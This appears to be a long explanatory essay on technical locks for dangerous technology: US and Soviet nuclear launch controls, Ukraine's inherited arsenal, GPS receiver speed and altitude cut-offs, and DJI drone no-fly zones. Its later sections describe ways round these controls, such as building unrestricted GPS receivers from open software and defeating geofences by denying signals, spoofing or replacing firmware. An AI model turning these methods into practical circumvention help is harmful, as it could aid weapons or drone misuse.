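After Blair's allegation attracted press attention, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The Air Force replied in 2014 that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile, as Blair quotes it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, which relies on a report in *Foreign Policy*, quotes the sentence without "or launch".

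In either version, the sentence denies only that the code was eight zeros, not that crews could once enable their missiles without receiving a code from anyone. Blair complains that the Air Force told Congress that crews had needed an outside code during the 1970s, but left out that this requirement began only in 1977. The Air Force's document also showed the newer panel, with its P7 setting.

Blair's evidence about the zeros is strong but not quite complete, because a panel's normal setting need not be its launch code. In the 1978 manual, P7P7P7P7P7P7 was a resting position, which the crew replaced with the real code. The 1973 checklist mostly resolves this problem, because a crew that followed it would have left the wheels at zero.

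However, the 1973 manual also describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to a second panel, which sent the enabling command. The equipment may therefore have stored a secret code and released it when set to zeros. If so, the Air Force's sentence could be literally true.

Whether the zeros were the code or merely released it would make little difference to security, because the crew already had everything they needed to enable the missiles. The Strategic Air Command's history confirms this, as it says the change was meant to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability". Blair calls the new panel the first technical obstacle to launching the missiles without authorisation. Until then, the Air Force had relied on the two-man rule, which Blair says crews had been breaking all along by sleeping on duty.

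The Strategic Air Command controlled the unlock codes but had in effect given them to the crews, so nobody had to break or bypass the lock. Blair argues that it did this because the Air Force worried more about anything that might slow a launch than about an unauthorised one. The command finally withheld the codes from crews when it wanted to relax another safeguard. Growing concern about disloyal or unstable insiders in the early 1970s may also have contributed to the change.

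### Forces that did without

For decades the US Navy used no PALs on its weapons at sea. A submarine is hard to capture, has no foreign custodians aboard, and is hard to reach by radio. Extremely low frequency radio can reach a submerged boat but carries only about one bit a minute after error correction, so a 12-digit code, which contains about 40 bits, would take about 40 minutes to send. Very low frequency radio is faster, at roughly the speed of a slow teleprinter, but with either system the crew would depend on a transmitter surviving long enough to send the code.

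The Navy relied on the crew instead. Launching a submarine's missiles required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the participation of most of the crew. This protects well against one deranged officer, but not if the crew goes along with the launch. Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, did have PALs, but the Navy activated them only when it brought the weapons ashore.

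Kennedy had ordered locks for the weapons of carrier aircraft in European waters, but that part of the order either lapsed or never took effect. Holifield and the Joint Chiefs largely got their way on ships. In the late 1990s the Navy began adding a control system, apparently similar to the coded switches on bombers, to its missile submarines.

Britain also chose to trust its officers. Kennedy's order covered American weapons assigned to British forces, but not the weapons Britain built for itself. Lemnitzer shared the British fear that an attack might kill everyone who knew the codes. The United States addressed this risk by storing PAL codes in many places, which made it more likely that a code would survive an attack, but also that one would leak.

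### Offering the locks to other nuclear states

The United States has offered details of PAL design to other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, which it approached as early as 1971. The Soviet government was not interested. By one American account, it relied on people watching other people, though a former Soviet general has implied that it also had some technical controls.

Giving a rival a better lock makes sense if the main worry is a rogue officer or a thief. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so a lock that prevented one would have protected Americans too. The offer was also less risky than it might seem, because learning how to unlock a stolen American weapon is of relatively little use to a state with its own nuclear weapons and far more useful to a state or group with none. The most sensitive part is probably the protective skin.

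A worried neighbour would want to know more than the design of a lock. The Minuteman panel had wheels, a switch and a place for a code, but for years it posed no technical obstacle to the crew. A foreign government that knew every detail of the hardware would still have had to see the checklist or talk to the crews to learn this. A state that accepts a lock from a rival also worries about whether the rival has kept a way to jam it.

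### The bombs still in Europe

As of November 2023, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that the United States kept about 100 nuclear bombs at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

The bombs once hung under alert aircraft but are now kept in vaults that sink into the floors of hardened aircraft shelters. Each vault holds up to four bombs. At Kleine Brogel in Belgium, an American squadron guards and maintains the bombs. If ordered to, it would hand them over to the Belgian air force, whose pilots would fly them to their targets. The Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian air forces train for this role.

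Knight-Boyle notes that the Department of Defense, in a November 2024 report to Congress, reaffirmed the President's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons. An ally that seized a bomb today would have to get it out of the vault and then defeat a much better lock than those from 1962.

But American officials still worry about host countries. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 of the bombs are at Incirlik in Turkey, and they cite a 2019 report that the Pentagon had reviewed plans to remove them because of security concerns. Turkey does not let the United States permanently base the aircraft for these bombs at Incirlik, so in a crisis American pilots would have to fly in to collect them.

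## Soviet missiles in Ukraine: a state holding weapons locked by another

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Moscow could launch the missiles in it, but Ukraine could not. This is the closest any nuclear lock is publicly known to have come to a real test, because Ukraine had missile designers, rocket factories and nuclear physicists, and the last warheads did not leave until June 1996.

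Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukrainian silos. Of these, 130 were SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 were SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. Ukraine also had 44 long-range bombers, and counts of their nuclear cruise missiles range from about 500 to 1,068. Another 2,600 to 2,900 weapons were tactical, such as artillery shells, mines and bombs, and all of these tactical weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992.

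Ukraine had not planned to keep the weapons. In July 1990, while it was still a Soviet republic, its parliament declared that it would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl accident had turned the public against anything nuclear, and politicians doubted that Ukraine could become fully independent while Moscow commanded missiles there.

### What Moscow had locked

Bruce Blair studied Soviet launch controls, partly by interviewing former Soviet missile officers. He explained in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R* (1992) that the General Staff in Moscow held the unlock codes for strategic weapons and would send them to the firing units only on the president's orders, passed through the defence minister. Blocking devices physically prevented a launch until the codes arrived. Higher headquarters could also disable launchers and lower command posts electronically.

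After the break-up, the four leaders agreed that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, would launch only with the consent of the other three, whom he could reach on a special telephone. But of the four, only Yeltsin had the briefcase that activated the launch system. In January 1992, Kazakhstan's president told a French minister that Yeltsin had issued a secret decree allowing himself to skip the call in an emergency.

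Anyone who got past the codes would still have had to retarget the missiles, whose computers held targets in the United States. To load new targets, Ukraine needed control of the command system and precise geographical data, which it had no satellites to collect. The SS-24 also could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out European Russia. The older SS-19, however, had flown about 1,000 kilometres in tests, roughly the distance from its main Ukrainian base to Moscow.

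The bombers' weapons had weaker protection. Soviet crews stored them about a mile from the runway, so their security depended heavily on the loyalty of the guards. The cruise missiles had coded locks, but Blair called the locks "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

Russia had other safeguards besides those locks. Nikolai Sokov, in a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), reports that the 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Russian defence ministry that looked after warheads, had the cruise missiles' flight data erased before the missiles' custodians switched allegiance to Ukraine. Blair (1993) writes that Russia was believed to have removed guidance components too. A missing part can be a better obstacle than a lock because the holder cannot bypass it and must build a replacement.

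### Whether the warheads had locks of their own

The sources disagree about whether Soviet warheads had internal locks like American PALs. The historian Mariana Budjeryn wrote in *Inheriting the Bomb* that all Soviet tactical weapons had them. In *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a debate with Budjeryn about her book, Polina Sinovets pointed out that General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the 12th Main Directorate from 1992 to 1997, dated the full installation of PALs on Russian nuclear forces to 1993. Budjeryn accepted that this left the question open for the weapons in Ukraine.

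Some evidence supports Budjeryn's original claim. Sokov reports the account of a former navigator who was serving at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, during the attempted coup of August 1991. In this account, specialists loaded nuclear weapons onto the base's strike aircraft and gave the crews an envelope with the codes for arming them. If the navigator remembered correctly, at least some tactical bombs needed a code before 1993.

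Blair's 1992 account may reconcile the two sides. According to it, all strategic weapons and most tactical ones needed a code from higher command, but the main safeguard for many cruise missiles and most tactical weapons was on the container or launcher. Most weapons could therefore have been behind a coded lock even though many had no such lock inside them. A state holding the weapons would have found these outer locks easier to bypass than internal ones.

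The question remains unresolved for the tactical weapons in Ukraine. Sinovets suspects that Russian officials weren't sure either, which would explain their hurry to get the weapons out. When Ukraine suspended the transfers in February 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were.

### Administrative control and the blocking button

The suspension came during a quarrel over Crimea and the Soviet Black Sea Fleet. On 5 April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk went further and decreed "administrative" control over the strategic forces in Ukraine, which covered running the units but not the power to launch. The transfers resumed later that month, after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainian observers check that Russia was destroying the tactical warheads.

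Three days before the decree, Kravchuk's Defence Council had met with the country's leading missile and nuclear experts. The only detailed account comes from Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister, who later led the parliamentary group that wanted to keep some of the missiles for a time. By his account, the meeting dealt mostly with how to disarm. The experts said Ukraine could not safely dismantle its missiles by the agreed 1994 deadline and should turn the uranium in the warheads into reactor fuel.

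Kravchuk also wanted a "blocking button" that would let Ukraine stop a launch from its territory. He feared that another country would retaliate against Ukraine for a strike that Moscow had ordered. The director of Khartron, a Kharkiv company that designed missile guidance systems, told the meeting that nobody could build such a button into the command system without Russia's consent.

Ukraine settled for cruder methods. Kravchuk and General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was not to carry out an order from Moscow without it. This arrangement depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. Blair reports that Kravchuk could apparently also cut communications at the army's headquarters in Vinnytsia, which normally relayed launch orders. He also reports that Moscow could bypass the headquarters in an emergency.

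Ukraine had more success gaining custody of the weapons. In February 1992 about half the officers of one heavy bomber division took an oath to Ukraine, and in May the staff of two warhead stores at air bases did the same. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, recalls Ukrainian officials saying in autumn 1993 that Ukrainians alone ran all the warhead stores. Retired Russian officers later confirmed this to him. Budjeryn had written that Moscow kept control of the central stores, but has since accepted the correction.

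### How long the codes would have lasted

Senior Russian officers told TIME, apparently in 1993, how long they thought Ukraine would need to get past the Russian controls. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* gives a longer estimate from Western analysts.

| Who made the estimate | Time | What Ukraine would have achieved | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Russian officers, in TIME | 6 to 12 months | Deciphering the launch codes, especially for cruise missiles and bombs | None |
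| Experts of Russia's missile forces, according to Sokov | 9 months | Operational control of the weapons | None |
| Blair | "Several months" | Missiles aimed at Moscow, with new targets loaded | Study of Soviet command systems; assumes that Russia does not interfere |
| Unnamed Western analysts, in Euromaidan Press | 12 to 18 months | Breaking the codes and full operational control | None |

Sinovets and Budjeryn give a combined range of 6 to 18 months. They cite two works from 1993, one by Martin DeWing and *Nuclear weapons in Ukraine* by Kincade, who calls the arsenal a "hollow threat, wasting asset" in the subtitle.

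These estimates agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Nobody has published a test or technical analysis of the locks that supports any of them. The two Russian figures may well come from the same people, who wanted the West to press Ukraine to disarm, which gave them a reason to make the danger sound imminent. The estimates also measure different things, since deciphering a code takes less work than fielding a missile that can hit Moscow.

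Still, no estimate exceeded a year and a half, and there were good reasons to expect the locks to fail eventually. Blair thought Ukraine's easiest route was to build new guidance and blocking devices for the SS-24s, which would have made the Russian codes irrelevant. Ukraine had helped make the weapons it held. The Pivdenmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24s, and another Ukrainian company, Monolit, had made command equipment for Soviet missiles, including devices that blocked unauthorised access. Khartron had designed the guidance for a different missile, the SS-18, although the SS-24's guidance came from Russia.

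Ukraine could probably have made the bombers' weapons usable sooner. The chief of the Russian General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, said that once the flight crews and the warhead custodians had taken the Ukrainian oath, Ukraine was capable of using nuclear weapons. Kolesnikov also had a reason to exaggerate, but his remark suggests he had little faith in the cruise missiles' locks.

### Whether Ukraine tried

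Russian officers quoted by TIME said that Ukraine was "going all out" to break the codes. Sinovets and Budjeryn found reports that the Russian military and the CIA had detected Ukrainian interference with the command system in 1993, but could not distinguish these reports from deliberate Russian alarmism. Sokov writes that work on taking control of the missiles reportedly continued at Khartron, probably until the end of 1992.

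The Ukrainian leaders Kravchuk and Kostenko both denied that the government ever seriously considered independent control of the weapons. General Anatoliy Lopata, who headed the Ukrainian General Staff, said that nobody ever asked the staff to prepare options for taking control.

In autumn 1991 a Ukrainian military study concluded that the country could in principle take over the weapons, but advised against it because of everything else a nuclear power needs. In mid-1993 the national space agency studied building a new control and guidance system for the SS-24s, along with plants for enriching uranium and making warheads. It found that all of this was possible and would cost about $3 billion.

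Historians disagree about how much Ukraine's leaders wanted the bomb. Sokov thinks they seriously considered it until their own experts talked them out of it. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that they hardly thought about nuclear deterrence and used the weapons mainly to bargain for money and security guarantees. The one prominent advocate of a deterrent, General Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to run it jointly with Russia and seemed to have the United States in mind as the enemy. Sinovets has since written, citing her interview with Kravchuk, that Kravchuk was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent in early 1992.

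### Upkeep, cost and pressure

Breaking the codes would have given Ukraine an ageing force. The SS-19s' service life was due to end in 1998, and their fuel was so toxic and corrosive that Kravchuk said the missiles could be more dangerous than Chernobyl. The warheads would have lasted another five to ten years. Ukraine could not enrich uranium, reprocess plutonium or build new warheads.

Ukraine depended on Russia even for routine upkeep. Yuri Dubinin, who led the Russian negotiators, recalls in Russia in Global Affairs that Russia offered to keep maintaining the warheads, but that Ukraine first wanted Russia to recognise it as their owner. Russia in turn needed Ukrainian factories to service some of its own missiles. According to an unconfirmed report, a Kharkiv institute obtained the maintenance manuals in December 1991 by asking a Russian weapons laboratory, which treated the request as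 routine.

Estimates of the cost varied even more than estimates of the time. Blair thought a first deterrent assembled from the inherited weapons would be fairly cheap. Euromaidan Press puts the price of an independent arsenal at nearly $2 billion, somewhat below the space agency's figure. The foreign ministry expected reprocessing to add $400 million to $500 million a year once the warheads expired. In November 1994 the new president, Leonid Kuchma, told parliament that producing warheads would take $160 billion to $200 billion over ten years. But Kuchma was trying to win a vote for disarmament, and Russia's atomic energy minister had valued the entire Russian nuclear complex at about $5 billion that year. Even $3 billion was a lot for a country whose economy was collapsing.

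Russia could also have used force. Blair warned in 1993 that a Ukrainian attempt to take full control of the missiles might lead to a military clash, and his estimate of several months applied only if Russia did not intervene. Russia also had economic leverage, because nuclear power stations running on Russian fuel supplied about 30 per cent of Ukraine's energy.

The United States wanted Russia to be the only nuclear successor to the Soviet Union. Budjeryn writes in *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* that Washington recognised Ukraine only after the new countries had formally placed the strategic weapons under a single command. It then withheld aid and security assurances until Ukraine agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. When the Ukrainian parliament voted in November 1993 to give up only 42 per cent of the warheads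 for the time being, Russia and the United States rejected the decision. Kravchuk later said that Ukraine had been on the brink of an economic blockade.

### What the lock contributed

In January 1994, two months after that vote, the three presidents agreed that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia and get reactor fuel in return for the uranium in them. The United States would help pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, a promise that Russia broke in 2014 and again in 2022.

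The lock alone can't explain this outcome. Ukrainians had custody of the bombers' warheads from May 1992, and the first strategic warheads left for Russia in March 1994. Those 22 months were longer than any estimate of the time needed to break the codes. Belarus and Kazakhstan also had Soviet strategic missiles but gave them up with much less argument. Neither had a missile industry like Ukraine's, and both were on better terms with Moscow.

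Ukraine probably never made a determined effort to get past the lock, so there is also no good evidence that the lock would have held. Cost, upkeep and foreign pressure gave Ukraine strong reasons not to, and its leaders may never have wanted a deterrent.

But the lock did give Russia and the United States time to threaten, bargain and pay before Ukraine could have a working arsenal. Without it, Ukraine might have had usable weapons as soon as enough officers switched their oath, during the quarrel over Crimea in spring 1992. Getting around the lock would have taken months of work in institutes with close ties to Russian ones, while Russian and American intelligence watched for signs of it. Blair had described Soviet safeguards similarly in 1992, saying they could hold off an attempt to get around them "for only a finite length of time".

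Moscow did not rely on that delay for the tactical weapons, whose locks were the most doubtful, and took them back to Russia within five months of the Soviet collapse.

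## Speed and altitude limits in civilian GPS receivers

Civilian GPS receivers are cheap, and anyone can buy one and take it apart. Many still have a built-in limit intended to keep them out of missiles. They stop reporting a position above 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) or above 18,000 metres, although some models stop only when they exceed both limits.

Engineers still often call these figures the CoCom limits, after the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994).

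### From satellite signals to a speed

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a signal that contains the time of transmission and the satellite's orbit. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, and the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix a position if the receiver had a perfect clock. But it has a cheap one, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth satellite. For each satellite it has the equation

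measured distance = true distance + c × b,

where c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for its three coordinates and b. (Someone who broadcasts false signals can therefore make it calculate a false position.)

A GPS receiver determines its speed mainly from the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when the source and the receiver move relative to each other. The main civilian GPS signal has a frequency of 1,575.42 megahertz. A receiver flying straight at a satellite at 515 metres per second picks it up about 2,700 hertz higher. The receiver measures the shifts from several satellites, corrects for the satellites' own motion, and calculates its velocity.

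The firmware needs the receiver's speed and altitude before it can compare them with a threshold, so a receiver over the limit works out its position and then withholds it. *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a page by the tracking-radio maker Raveon, describes how the Trimble Copernicus receiver does this. Above 1,000 knots or 18,000 metres, the receiver stops giving out both its position and the underlying satellite measurements, and it keeps resetting itself until it is back within the limits.

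The manufacturer can lift the limits by selling the same receiver with different firmware. *Export laws don't just affect crypto* (Green, 1996) quotes the data sheet of a receiver that worked up to 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots. In the small print, the manufacturer offered American customers higher altitudes and "velocities up to 25,000 nautical miles-per-hour", which exceeds Earth's escape velocity.

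### What the export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001) listed four kinds of GPS receiver that needed an export licence from the State Department, which oversees arms sales. One was any receiver designed to give results "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater". A company could sell such a receiver at home, or abroad with a licence, or it could build in a cut-off so that the receiver no longer fit that description. The rules have therefore been less direct than Raveon's statement that the US Department of Commerce requires these limits in all exportable GPS products.

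Companies had good reason to avoid the State Department's arms rules. In Inside GNSS's *U.S. Eases Export Regulations for GPS Receivers*, a Commerce Department official complained that firms under those rules paid at least $2,250 a year even if they exported nothing, and could owe a $250 fee on an item that sold for $200. Putting a listed receiver in an ordinary commercial satellite also brought the whole satellite under the rules.

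Inside GNSS reported that the State Department would drop the 60,000-foot and 1,000-knot category in November 2014, while the Commerce Department added a control on airborne receivers that work above 600 metres per second. That threshold matches the one in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among 35 states to restrict exports that could help others build missiles. Its technical annex, MTCR (2024), lists the controlled equipment, and each member applies the list through its own laws. Kim (2022) explains in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* that the United States does so through its munitions list and its Commerce list.

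| Text | Receivers it covers | Speed or altitude threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US Munitions List, before November 2014 | Those designed to work high and fast, among others | 60,000 feet and 1,000 knots |
| Missile Technology Control Regime annex, 2024 | Those designed or modified for use in the air, among others | 600 m/s |
| US Commerce Control List, 2026 | Same as the regime's annex | 600 m/s |
| US Munitions List, 2026 | Those specially designed for military use, for decrypting the military signal, for certain anti-jamming antennas, or for large missiles and drones | None needed for a receiver to be on the list |

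According to the International Trade Compliance Update, the US Commerce Department corrected two entries on its control list in December 2018 because it had failed to take over controls on some receivers that no longer belonged on the munitions list. It expected the correction to produce only 12 licence applications a year.

Neither American list now has an altitude threshold for these receivers. The speed threshold in *The Commerce Control List*, as published online in the government's eCFR, applies only to receivers designed or modified for use in the air. Kim notes that ordinary commercial receivers usually fall under a catch-all entry with much lighter controls. A manufacturer that still cuts off its receivers at 18,000 metres is following a rule the United States has abandoned, perhaps out of caution or because it hasn't rewritten the firmware.

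### Balloons and the word "and"

The old American text joined its altitude and speed conditions with "and", so a receiver that worked at 30,000 metres but only at low speed was not restricted, and neither was one that worked at high speed but only near the ground. Firmware could comply by cutting out only when the receiver was both too high and too fast.

Perens (2020), in *GPS limits*, replies to a message from Phil Karn, a fellow radio amateur, who had observed that some manufacturers' receivers stop working only when both the altitude and velocity limits are reached, while others stop at either one. Stopping at either limit is the cautious choice for a company with few customers above 18,000 metres, since such a receiver also meets a rule that requires it to stop when both are reached.

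The altitude limit can interrupt tracking of weather balloons, which pose no missile threat. A balloon may reach 30,000 metres without ever moving much faster than the wind. If it climbs at 5 metres per second, it spends 40 minutes rising from 18,000 to 30,000 metres. A receiver that shuts off only when both the speed and altitude limits are exceeded tracks it all the way. If exceeding either limit is enough to shut the receiver off, it gives no position for those 40 minutes or for the first part of the fall after the balloon bursts, and then has to find the satellites again on the way down. The balloon's owner may not learn which kind of receiver it carries until the flight.

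### How far a slow rocket can fly

A simple calculation shows which weapons the speed limit can affect. A ballistic missile is under power for only the first part of its flight and then coasts like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile that leaves the ground at speed v and angle θ travels

R = v² sin(2θ)/g,

where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 metres per second squared. The range is greatest at 45 degrees, where R = v²/g. The lowest speed that gives a range R is therefore

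v = √(gR).

Without air resistance, a ballistic missile would have to reach about 1,700 metres per second to fly 300 kilometres, more than three times the 1,000-knot limit (515 metres per second). A missile that stayed below that limit would fly at most about 27 kilometres, and one that stayed below the Missile Technology Control Regime's limit of 600 metres per second would fly at most about 37. Air resistance shortens both distances.

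An "and" receiver is more permissive. A missile launched at 45 degrees rises to a quarter of its range, so it passes 60,000 feet only if its range is more than about 73 kilometres. On this simple model, an "and" receiver would work throughout the flight of a rocket with a 70-kilometre range, even though the rocket would reach about 830 metres per second. On a missile with a 300-kilometre range, it would work for the first 18 kilometres of the climb, when the engine is burning and the missile can still correct its course.

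Neither version affects a subsonic cruise missile or drone. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second near the ground and more slowly in the cold air higher up, so a subsonic aircraft always stays well below 515 metres per second. The firmware cannot distinguish a drone carrying explosives for 1,000 kilometres at 50 metres per second from a light aircraft. The regime also covers receivers designed or modified for missiles and large drones, whatever their speed, but firmware can measure only how fast a receiver is moving and cannot identify what it is attached to.

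Even a ballistic missile does not need a satellite receiver in flight. Gyroscopes and accelerometers guided missiles for decades before GPS, which is why export lists cover those parts too. A crew can also use an ordinary receiver to find a mobile launcher's exact position before firing, because a stationary receiver stays under the speed limit.

These calculations show what the limit could stop in principle. It is much harder to judge how many missile builders it has stopped, because a weapons programme that hit the cut-off and switched to another receiver would have no reason to announce it.

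### Receivers without the limit

A legitimate customer can get an unrestricted receiver under licence. Satellites need one because those in low orbit travel at over 7,000 metres per second, far above either threshold. Kim explains that the United States lists spacecraft receivers under a separate entry and that exporters can often send them to 37 allied countries without applying for a licence. The regime's annex lets members export a receiver as part of a satellite or a crewed aircraft. These rules make sense for trade, but they make unrestricted receivers an ordinary commercial product, and keeping them away from missile builders depends on checking the customer.

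Engineers can also write new software for an ordinary receiver design. In *A GPS Tracking System with Onboard IIP Prediction for Sounding Rockets*, Montenbruck and Markgraf describe doing this at the German space agency in 2003 for sounding rockets, which carry experiments to the edge of space or beyond and then fall back. They used the Orion, a prototype that the chip company Mitel had designed as a cheap receiver for the mass market. Mitel had published the design and, for a time, made the source code available.

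The published changes addressed engineering problems and did not involve bypassing a lock. The original software was designed for a slow-moving receiver, so it searched for satellite signals at the wrong frequencies when the Doppler shift was large. Montenbruck and Markgraf changed it to account for the receiver's velocity and turned off a filter based on straight-line motion. They also stored the planned flight path in the receiver's memory so that, if it lost the signals, it could calculate which satellites should be overhead and which frequencies to search.

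One of their simulated flights, of a VS-30 rocket, peaked at 1,680 metres per second, almost exactly what the simple formula gives for a missile with a 300-kilometre range. Another reached 3,330 metres per second. The new software also predicted, twice a second, where the rocket would land if its engine stopped at that moment. It started from the same flat-Earth trajectory as the calculation above, then corrected for the Earth's curvature and rotation and for weaker gravity at altitude. Safety officers need this prediction to decide whether to abort a flight, but it would also help someone aim a missile.

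In 2003 this was specialist work, although several universities had rebuilt the Orion for their own projects and two small satellites had flown it. Since then, hobbyists have moved more of the receiver into software. *Simulating GPS with LimeSDR and Receiving it with an RTL-SDR* describes a project by Phillip Hahn, who wanted to track a high-powered rocket and could not use a commercial receiver because of the limits. Hahn used an RTL-SDR, a cheap USB radio that passes raw signals to a computer, where a program called SoftGNSS did the receiver's calculations. To test the system, Hahn simulated the signals that a small Japanese satellite launcher would receive in flight, and the software recovered the trajectory from them.

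Building a receiver without speed and altitude limits doesn't require breaking into a locked one. The satellites broadcast the civilian signal to everyone, its format is public, and software that calculates position from it has no such limits unless its author adds them. This software is free to download, so the only expenses are the radio and the work of making it survive a launch.

Export law does little to stop the software from spreading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014), replying to a public comment on the new rules, stated that publicly available software is by definition not subject to those regulations. It added that Americans remain barred from certain activities even if all the technology involved is public. The law can therefore still punish an American engineer who helps a foreign missile programme, but it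 cannot stop that programme from downloading the code.

Russia, the European Union and China also run global navigation systems (GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou, respectively). The regime's annex names all three, so member states should control fast airborne receivers regardless of which system the receivers use. But China is not a member, and American export rules have little effect on receivers that a foreign company designs and builds without American parts.

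### Degrading the signal at its source

The United States once restricted civilian GPS without relying on limits in the receivers. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it made the civilian signal less accurate, mainly by adding small, changing errors to the timing of each satellite's signal. Civilian receivers were then usually accurate only to within about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that let them remove the errors.

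Degrading the satellite signal had two advantages over a limit in firmware. It affected every civilian receiver, even one that its owner had built from scratch, because new software could not recover timing information that the satellite had not sent. It also affected slow weapons as much as fast ones. A 1,000-knot limit would not stop a cruise missile that flies below that speed, but an error of 100 metres could make the missile miss the building it was aimed at.

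But users got around it with a second receiver. A ground station at an exactly surveyed position can calculate its true distance to each satellite and compare it with the distance measured from the signal. The difference is the error, which the station broadcasts by radio. A nearby receiver has almost the same error for the same satellite, so it subtracts the broadcast error and gets a position accurate to a few metres. The station needs no military keys, but it has to update its corrections every few seconds because the errors keep changing.

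The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations to guide ships into harbours. The stations broadcast corrections for the errors that another part of the government was adding to GPS signals, and anyone with a suitable radio could receive them for free. The technique required a station within a few hundred kilometres, so it was less useful to an attacker far from any network, though a state could set up its own.

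During the Gulf conflict of 1990 and 1991, the United States was short of military receivers and its troops carried civilian ones, so it temporarily turned off Selective Availability, the deliberate errors in the civilian signal. President Clinton ended the policy permanently at the start of May 2000, and civilian receivers immediately became several times more accurate without any change to their firmware. The military planned to jam civilian signals in war zones instead. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal.

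## No-fly zones in civilian drones

A consumer drone uses its satellite receiver to hover in place, and its maker can use the same receiver to keep it out of no-fly zones. DJI began doing this in 2013. One estimate from 2017 put its share of small drones at about 72 per cent, so its map of no-fly zones affected most people who flew one. Anyone could buy the drones in an electronics shop, and their owners ranged from hobbyists to armies.

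### From a position to a refusal

The drone calculated its position from satellite signals and compared it with a stored map. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes the four kinds of zone on the map in 2018.

| Zone | What happened there | Who could lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The app showed a message | No limit to lift |
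| Enhanced Warning | The app showed a message and blocked flight until the user overrode it | Any user, in the app |
| Authorization | The drone would not fly | A user with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | The drone would not fly | DJI, on application |

*Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reports that users verified their DJI accounts with a phone number and a credit card. Unlocking a Restricted Zone took longer because a DJI employee had to read every application.

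A DJI drone inside a Restricted Zone would not take off. One that reached the border from outside slowed down and hovered, according to DJI's description in Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. If it got in, it landed by itself. The pilot could steer it sideways on the way down but could not make it climb.

Around an airport, drones could not fly at all within an inner circle. Outside the circle, a ceiling began at 20 metres and rose at an angle of 15 degrees, out to a distance of a mile. At d metres from the circle, the ceiling was therefore

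20 + d × tan 15° ≈ 20 + 0.27d metres.

The built-in height limit reached 400 feet (122 metres), the usual legal maximum for small drones in the United States, about 380 metres out. Beyond that point, it restricted only pilots who were already breaking the legal height limit.

Circular zones also fit airports poorly, because aircraft come in low along the line of the runway. AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* reported that in 2018 DJI added bow-tie-shaped zones that protected runway approaches, and polygonal zones around other sensitive sites.

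### Where a holder could interfere

A holder could attack the position signal, the map, the app or the firmware.

DJI said in 2015 that the restrictions would apply in every flight mode as long as the drone was receiving satellite signals, according to The Robot Report. This was a weakness because a drone without signals can't check its position against the map. In *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, Hollister quotes Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, as conceding that a pilot who cut a drone off from GPS could fly it anywhere.

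False signals are harder to produce but more versatile, because they can shift a drone's calculated position out of a no-fly zone or into one. A drone that wrongly calculates that it is at an airport should not take off, or should land if it is already flying. Soldiers therefore had a reason to remove the limit even where DJI had drawn no zones.

A drone's map of no-fly zones was only as current as its last update. Kedmey (2015) pointed out in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* that most owners could decline the "mandatory" update DJI announced in January 2015 and would miss only later features. The problem was worse for temporary zones, such as one over a forest fire, because these reached a drone only if its owner connected to the internet after DJI had drawn them.

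The app that showed the warnings and handled the unlocking ran on the drone user's own phone or controller. In an Enhanced Warning Zone, the user could unlock flight by pressing a button, without tampering with the app.

Replacing the firmware was the most thorough attack, since the firmware compared the position with the map and held back the motors. (A maker can make this harder by having the device reject firmware without its cryptographic signature.) By 2017 at least one company was selling chips that disabled the zones, according to VICE's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*

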